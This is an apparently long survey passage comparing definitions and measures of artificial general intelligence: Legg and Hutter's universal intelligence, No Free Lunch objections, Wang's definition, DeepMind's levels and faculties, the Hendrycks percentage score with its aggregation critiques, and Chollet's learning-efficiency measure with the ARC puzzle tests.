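The choice of machine matters little when measuring the complexity of a string. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to *K*. Legg and Hutter thought that this partly protected their measure from the effects of the choice, but they conceded that the ranking of agents could change.

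Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The same method can give AIXI, which has the highest possible score under one machine, a score close to the minimum under another. Conversely, any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like under a suitable machine.

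Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". That is fair to the mathematical measure but would be misleading about a sensible test, since they themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. However, nobody has found a rule that separates natural machines from unnatural ones. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation never converges on an answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to pick the standard. This rule may also exclude too few machines. By Leike and Hutter's upper bound, about ten bits are enough to run the standard machine on a rigged one that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy unless it expects a reward below 0.001.

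*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that an AIXI with a bad starting assumption may never learn to act optimally, and that adding a good exploration method helps. Even with better exploration, the examiner has to choose a machine on which to score the agent.

The three-environment case is deliberately exaggerated. It gives one environment 57 per cent of the total weight, and no ordinary programming language could describe an interesting environment in one bit. With infinitely many environments and a choice between two ordinary languages, the differences might largely cancel out. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but did not prove it. An examiner could at least run the test in several ordinary languages and report only the rankings that hold in all of them.

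### The No Free Lunch objection

Some critics claim that universal intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the versions for learning as holding that all learners are equally accurate on average if all problems are equally likely. For example, if all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, the digit after 0, 0 is as likely to be 1 as 0. A learner that predicts patterns will continue and one that predicts they will break are therefore both right half the time.

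Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally. A long run of zeros has far more weight than most irregular sequences of the same length, so an agent does better if it expects patterns.

The reply is right, but unequal weights alone are not quite enough to make it so. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to unequal distributions and worked out exactly when it still holds. The original theorem is about searching for the best value of a function. It requires the set of problems to be closed under permutation, which means that if a function is in the set, so is every version with its values shuffled. For example, walking uphill helps find the highest point on a smooth hill, but it no longer helps if the heights are shuffled at random across the map. If the hill and all its shuffled versions count equally, a search method gains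 nothing on average. Weighting by simplicity gives the hill far more weight than most of the shuffled maps, because a short formula describes the hill while most of the maps need a long list of heights. Legg and Hutter leave open whether some other theorem limits the agents that a computer can run, but they knew of none.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument, that humans have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They were answering Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had objected that Goldfeder and colleagues confuse general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The claim about functions is surely true if every function counts equally. But if simpler functions get more weight, an infinitesimal fraction of the functions can have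 most of the total weight, so the count alone does not show that humans or machines would score badly.

The objection forces defenders of the measure to explain why it should favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real-world data are simple far more often than they would be by chance. They also found that neural networks designed for one field, such as vision, can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even language models with random, untrained parameters favour simple sequences. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts much of this but asks "low complexity relative to what, and why", which brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine. It also objects that any argument from past success assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which an account of learning was meant to justify. *A Decision Theoretic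 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. So No Free Lunch does not make universal intelligence impossible, but anyone who ranks general learners is assuming something about which problems are common.

### Whether AGI can be defined without a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the claim that a system is AGI is incomplete until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power and time. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, including competence across most of the tasks, transfer of experience from old tasks to new ones, and accurate confidence in its own answers. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without these details is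 undefined, which is worse than being false because no evidence could count for or against it.

The conclusion is sensible, but some of the theorems prove less than their titles suggest. To prove that AGI is relative to the task distribution, Majumdar takes a system that is better at one task than another and sets the pass marks between its two levels of performance. The system then qualifies as AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does. Nobody who calls a system general has in mind a world with one task, so this proves only that some extreme change of tasks would alter the verdict.

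Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy AGI status, but the proof relies on a larger change. Suppose the definition lets a system fail 5 per cent of its tasks. The proof then gives more than 5 per cent of the probability to a task the system can't do. A system that never fails on the current mix would still meet the breadth condition after any shift of 5 per cent or less. A tiny shift could remove the status of a system already near the limit, such as one that fails on 4.9 per cent of the current mix.

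Another theorem concerns systems that must do well under every possible mix of a finite set of tasks. The lowest average such a system can get under any mix is its performance on its worst task. A system that passed every task would therefore pass under every mix, whatever the probabilities of the tasks, but someone would still have to choose which tasks to include.

Universal intelligence meets Majumdar's main demand once the examiner chooses a reference machine, because that choice sets the simplicity weights, which determine how much each environment counts. But Wang criticizes the definition for not including a resource budget.

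### Wang's definition: adapting with too little

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". An agent has insufficient knowledge when it meets a problem it has no reliable method for solving, and insufficient resources when it has to act before it can consider every option. Emergency room doctors are often in both situations at once.

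Wang's definition excludes the list-sorting program, as he requires, because the program has a method that always works and enough time to finish. It also excludes AIXI, which never runs out of time. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and Wang's definition excludes this machine too, because the table never adapts. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it scored well across a wide range of environments, because they don't care how an agent gets its results.

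Legg and Hutter object to mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that the condition is superfluous if every real system has limited resources, and wrong if someone invents an unbelievably powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

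The condition is not superfluous, because a finite machine can still have all the time and knowledge it needs for a particular job, as the sorting program does. The rat is a good argument against defining intelligence as efficiency, but Wang's definition does not rate a system as more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The imaginary supercomputer is a more serious problem for him. If it cured diseases and proved theorems by checking every possibility, most people would probably call it intelligent, but Wang would have to say that it did this without intelligence. No such computer exists, though, so the choice between the definitions depends on what they are for. Wang's gives more guidance to an engineer who has to build something that works on real hardware.

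### Applying these definitions to present-day AI

An examiner could test a language model on Legg and Hutter's terms by describing each observation and reward in text and treating the model's reply as an action. The score would measure the model and its harness together. It would be an estimate that depended on the chosen reference machine and the sample of environments, so it could more easily support a comparison between two models than a judgment of either one alone.

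A score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence could not show that a model had reached AGI, because the measure sets no threshold for it. The scale has one natural reference point, which is the score of one half that an agent acting at random gets under a symmetric choice of weights mentioned by Leike and Hutter. There is no established score for humans. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they say that only experiments could settle the question.

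Wang's definition does not specify how much adaptation is enough or how long it must last, so two people could apply it to the same language model and disagree. A language model adapts within a conversation, for instance when a user corrects it or teaches it the rules of a new game, but this does not update its underlying knowledge.

An image generator fits Legg and Hutter's framework less well, because it often has no clear environment or reward. For such cases, *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) proposes another species-neutral definition, the ability to produce more examples of a concept from given ones. If judges can't tell a model's pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, from genuine ones, the model is intelligent with respect to that concept. A system has general intelligence if it can do this for a wide range of concepts. The definition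 is easy to test but very permissive. Ng accepts that a species displays intelligence by producing generations of offspring, which is far from what most people mean by the word.

These definitions still depend on human choices. In Ng's scheme, somebody has to pick the concepts and the judges, and Ng expects concepts that serve human needs to get the most attention. For universal intelligence, somebody has to choose the reference machine, how to sample the environments, and what earns a reward. In chess the rules determine the reward, but Legg and Hutter admit that the universe does not define rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would include a separate system of goals.

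Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric", and they are right that it takes neither its tasks nor its pass mark from humans. Choosing a programming language for mathematical convenience does not turn the definition into a test of whether a machine resembles a person. But the concept itself came from the study of people. Legg and Hutter modelled their informal definition on what experts had written about human intelligence, and they cite IQ tests to support their use of Occam's razor. Chen's complaint that existing definitions of intelligence are anthropocentric is true of universal intelligence only in this sense.

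## Definitions based on human mental abilities

Another family of definitions compares a system with people, one mental ability at a time, to set a threshold for AGI, which universal intelligence and Wang's definition lack. Google DeepMind published a scale of this kind in 2023. In October 2025, a paper by 33 authors introduced a percentage score based on the same idea, and in March 2026 DeepMind published its ten faculties and a plan for testing them.

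### Separating performance from generality

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris et al. (2023) agreed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that range is crucial, but argued that quality matters too, so a model's range does not yet count for much if it can do mathematics but often gets it wrong.

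They therefore rate a system on two scales. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. Performance is how well it does compared with people, and it has five levels above ordinary software:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
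- Superhuman: better than every human.

A narrow system can rank high on this scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, which is a Virtuoso at Go and can do nothing else. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. These models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues considered closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

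Nobody can apply the scale precisely without a list of the tasks that "most" refers to. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous ratings will require a standard benchmark, which they do not supply. The scale also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized having only two grades and proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

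Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. They argue that requiring consciousness would be impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it. They also argue that AGI does not seem to need brain-like processes, since language models succeed without learning the way people do. Their other reason is that a system's effects on the world depend on what it can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems, which get as many answers right as people do, from human-like systems, which also make similar mistakes and are unsure about similar things. Definitions based on human mental abilities require only human-level performance.

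An examiner can still have good reason to care about the process behind a program's answers. A program that has memorised the answers to one exam will fail a slightly different exam, and someone who knows how it works can predict this before setting the second one. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that research into the inner workings of models may eventually make it possible to measure processes as well.

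### A percentage score from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests, to decide which abilities this includes.

Psychologists built the theory by giving large numbers of people many different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know more facts, so psychologists attribute both to one underlying ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who helped combine the work of Cattell, Horn and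 Carroll into one theory, is a co-author of the AGI definition.

One of McGrew's lists has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total, and a system needs 100 per cent to count as AGI.

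| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
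| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 are for vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Thirteen are for mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and both often invented facts. One question in the retrieval domain is which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought one.

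The total is less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify a large set of tasks but no fixed dataset. They leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and they expect different graders to reach different totals. This keeps the definition from going out of date when a benchmark becomes too easy or its questions leak, but it also means that 57 per cent is one group's judgment.

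The choice of domains also affects the total. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had combined the two and averaged over nine domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases its own measure of generality on the same theory but keeps only five domains and scores each 0, 0.5 or 1. Aguilera Briones points out that the theory does not specify how to weight the domains or adapt human tests to machines, and that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

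In August 2026 the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent is therefore the score of a 2025 model, GPT-5, and not of newer ones. In October 2025 the group thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year, because of unsolved problems such as invented facts and continual learning.

### DeepMind's ten faculties and the Kaggle contest

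Burnell and colleagues instead divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control your own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

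The two schemes give some abilities very different importance. Understanding other people's beliefs makes up 2 per cent of the Hendrycks score, as part of reasoning, while social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Mathematics is one of the Hendrycks domains but not one of DeepMind's faculties. DeepMind also leaves speed off its list, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommends measuring it separately for every faculty.

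DeepMind's test protocol has three stages. First, examiners give the system many tasks for each faculty, chosen to isolate that faculty as far as possible. The questions must be private, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format, since an unusual format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability. Next, the examiners give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they rank the system against that sample in each faculty, which produces a cognitive profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

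Burnell and colleagues want each percentile reported with an estimate of its uncertainty. They also recognize that some of the necessary tests do not exist. Good benchmarks cover some kinds of problem solving and knowledge, though many of these are public, and there are large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

To fill the gaps, DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest for new tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes, half divided among five tracks (the four abilities just mentioned and executive functions) and half for the four best entries overall. Google scheduled the winners to be announced on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant in the executive functions track, describes the aim as telling whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from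 its training data. The entrants designed tests and tried them on leading models, but a winning test would supply only one part of a cognitive profile. Working out a model's percentile would still require scores on that test from the adult sample.

### Which humans set the standard

A system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 100 people in a representative sample of 1,000 adults can program, and that a system programs better than 50 of those 100. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with the people who can program, which puts it at the 50th percentile and makes it Competent. Compared with the whole sample, it is at the 95th percentile, because it also outperforms the 900 who can't program.

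These standards are easy to confuse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. The two differ because Competent AGI has to match the median programmer, and the median adult in the example cannot program at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree guarantees. But they reject the combined knowledge of all educated people as a standard, so a system could meet their definition of AGI while knowing less law than a lawyer and less medicine than a doctor. A definition that required the best expert's performance in every field would exclude every human, so it is better suited to superintelligence.

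Even the median is a hard standard if a system has to reach it in every faculty, and most people would not meet it. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms at memory may not be the people it outperforms at reasoning. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the proportion. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, it is one in 11.

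Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Ying and colleagues show why examiners can't assume that people would get full marks. They took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The official label for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. On questions like these, a model could lose marks for answering as most people do. The gap would probably be smaller in arithmetic,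 because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective subjects.

### Combining ten scores into one

A system that gets full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Its minimum, the score in its weakest domain, is also zero. A second system that scores 80 per cent in every domain gets 80 per cent under all three rules, so the choice of rule determines which system ranks higher.

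Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. In people, Fourati argues, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a system that completely lacks one of these is not general, however good its average. The rules above all belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

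Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the domain scores. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and lower values of $p$ punish weak domains more. As $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati considers the minimum impractical, because the total would not change until the weakest domain improved. The proposed measure instead averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4 from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 per cent. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

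The new figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. The formula breaks down for zeros when $p$ is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so the system with nine full marks and a zero would get a geometric mean of 25 per cent, and about 38 per cent on Fourati's overall measure. Using one hundredth of full marks instead would raise the overall score to about 56 per cent, yet a short test could not distinguish an ability of one hundredth from one of a millionth. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its 24 per cent also depends on the replacement value.

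Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24 per cent is much closer to these results than 58 per cent is. This is weak evidence, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason it should equal a percentage of human ability.

Strict scoring rules also give strange results for people. A deaf mathematician who scored zero in auditory processing would get an overall score of zero under the minimum or the geometric mean, and few people would accept that as a measure of general intelligence. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because high scores in some abilities can make up for a zero in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the Hendrycks definition as a flat checklist and asks whether a system that retains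 nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, even if it earns nine points for speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this, saying that other weights could be reasonable and that a system with 90 per cent overall but nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems qualify as AGI under their definition, because under any of these rules only a system with full marks in every domain gets 100 per cent. It does affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, which matters to anyone who quotes 57 per cent as a sign that AI is more than halfway there. DeepMind avoids a total, but when it requires a system to beat the median in all ten faculties, it in effect uses the lowest score.

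### Whether human abilities are the right categories for machines

The main objection to the Hendrycks definition is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind it came from factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at differences between people. If all healthy adults had some ability to the same degree, the method could not detect it, however much people relied on it. A similar study of cars would find engine power and fuel economy but not wheels, because every car has them. The resulting list would be a poor guide to what a new kind of vehicle was missing.

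Machines can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for storing new long-term memories. This combination is rare in people, though some patients with severe amnesia keep much of what they learned earlier but can't form new memories. It can be normal for a language model because the model acquires most of its knowledge in training. A psychologist can infer a good deal about a person's related abilities from a few tests, but the same kind of inference could be badly wrong for a machine.

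Hendrycks and colleagues mention studies in which the various capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. The correlation suggests that machine abilities have some common structure, but it could just mean that larger models are better at most things, and it does not show that the human categories are the right ones.

The group defends its choice by saying that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. It also argues that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for strength in one to mask weakness in another. The objection applies less to Burnell and colleagues because they draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, as well as differences between people. For instance, evidence that people can learn skills separately from facts is a reason to test the two kinds of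 learning separately.

Burnell and colleagues also accept part of the objection. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably do not matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities missing from the list. Some systems already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no human can do. For this ability, Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. For memory, they drop the division into short-term and long-term stores, because it describes the human brain and may not apply to a machine. They measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

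These replies work if the question is whether a machine can do what people can do, since it would then have to match the human abilities on the list. They don't show that a low score in some faculty will make a machine fail at a particular job. A person with a poor memory would struggle as a receptionist, but a machine might manage by looking everything up. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this.

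### Testing a model or a whole system

Hendrycks and colleagues would call the machine receptionist's method a "capability contortion", which means using a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. In their two main examples, a model with a very large context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) rereads a whole conversation instead of remembering it, and a model with a search tool looks up facts that it cannot reliably recall. They warn that these workarounds make models seem more general than they are. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might continually adjust the model's internal parameters.

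Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose how a new system works, and its parts may not be separable. They add that a modular machine is not unusual, since the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions.

The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same product. Suppose an assistant saves notes about each user in a database and reads them before every conversation. It could answer several of the sample questions that Hendrycks and colleagues use for memory storage, such as recalling a grocery list. The assistant has some long-term memory if judged by its answers, but only a workaround if judged by their remarks on contortions. If they withheld the marks only because the memory was in a database, they would be judging the process, although their definition is about capabilities.

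A longer test would settle the matter better. An examiner could have the assistant work on a project for several weeks, change some of the instructions partway through, and check whether it applies the right ones without a reminder. The assistant will fail if its notes become too long or contradictory, which would justify the group's warning, but if it does as well as a person would, it is hard to see what ability it lacks.

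Both kinds of test are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. A customer who wants to know what a product can do should look at a test of the whole system. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model learns better than the last one should give both the same tools, because changing the harness alone can move a score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who claims that "the model" has reached human level should therefore say which tools it had and whether the people in the comparison had them too.

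## Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nearly full marks for general knowledge, although it had learned from far more text than any person could read. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence has to account for such advantages. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills.

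### How developers can buy skill

Chollet thinks that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. One way is to build in knowledge. An engineer could work out how to solve a certain kind of IQ question and write the method into a program. The program would then answer such questions correctly, but the only intelligence involved would be the engineer's. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

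The other way is to add data. A program could store every situation it meets in a video game along with a good response, then handle each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. It would hardly generalise, yet with unlimited practice data it could master any video game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

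Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess using abilities that would also help them with many other subjects. Deep Blue did not need those abilities. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. He thinks the mistake was the earlier assumption that a machine would need all the same abilities as a human player.

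### The measure, term by term

In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

$$\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Three of the terms refer to the "solution", the shortest program that does the task well enough.

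- Skill is the average score that the system's finished program would get in fresh situations after training.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it started on the task. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that is learning chess loses almost nothing for knowing French history.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, in the same units. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs 100, Chollet counts 10 steps for one and 100 for the other.
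- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if you combine the system's priors with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Value is how much the examiner cares about the task, which Chollet accepts is subjective.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, that only points above zero are true, fits both. Then a new point, −0.1, is also labelled "true". The short rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The task is difficult in Chollet's sense because the simplest rule that fits the training points fails on the new one.

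The following table compares three imaginary systems that reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A test of skill alone would rank A, B and C equally. This definition rates B as less intelligent than A because B needed to see the same information several times to learn it, which is why its experience can exceed 1. C needed very little experience, but its engineers had built in nine-tenths of the solution. This counts against C twice, because it increases C's priors and leaves little for C to work out.

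If the simplest rule that fits the training examples keeps working, Chollet's formula sets the generalization difficulty to zero, so the system gets no credit for finding the rule, however quickly it does so. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would therefore get no credit, although Legg and Hutter's measure rewards this preference for simple patterns. Chollet admits that this may seem counter-intuitive, but argues that intelligence means being ready for surprises. Most people, however, would also call it intelligent to spot a simple rule quickly.

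Nobody can calculate the formula's exact result for a real system, for the same reason as with universal intelligence. Chollet meant the formula to guide research and test design, not to be the one true definition, so it is an explication in Carnap's sense.

### Why the tasks are human ones

Averaging requires a range of tasks, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. He takes the No Free Lunch theorem to mean that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and people are born with such assumptions.

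He compares intelligence with physical fitness. The human body evolved for life on the East African savannah and can also climb Everest, but it is useless on the surface of Venus. He thinks the mind is broad and limited in the same way. People given a map with a few towns quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a computer that always picks the farthest town as its next stop. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

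Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". His argument shows that somebody must choose a range of tasks, just as somebody must choose a reference machine for universal intelligence, but not that the range has to be human. He settles on human tasks for the practical reason that researchers can't meaningfully assess any others at present. He allows that a machine could one day learn more efficiently than people, or learn things they can't.

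A fair comparison also requires similar starting points. Chollet bases his on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. It holds that infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some things to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and of shapes in space. A test for people and machines should assume only this knowledge, so it should not use language or even learned symbols such as arrows.

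### From the formula to the ARC puzzles

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or by extending a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid and has three tries to get the answer exactly right.

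The score is the share of puzzles solved. Examiners do not divide it by priors and experience, or weight it by generalization difficulty, which Chollet listed as an unsolved problem of the test. He tried instead to control these factors by giving every test-taker the same few examples and using puzzles that are new to the system and its developers. If the puzzles are new, earlier training gives a system little relevant information, and the score is a reasonable substitute for a measure of efficiency. But if developers have trained the system on thousands of similar puzzles, its priors are large and the score does not account for them.

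The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, believes that something like this has happened. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think identifying 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle. This is the correct ARC colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The foundation adds that a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the results. The colours are good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but they don't show how much it was trained on such puzzles or whether Google intended it.

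Scores on the first test stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In March 2025, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation changed the format for its next test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures, conventions such as green for "go", and resemblances to existing video games. They made 25 games public and test leading models on 55 others,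 called the "semi-private" set.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes, and thinking between actions does not count. For each level, the examiners divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

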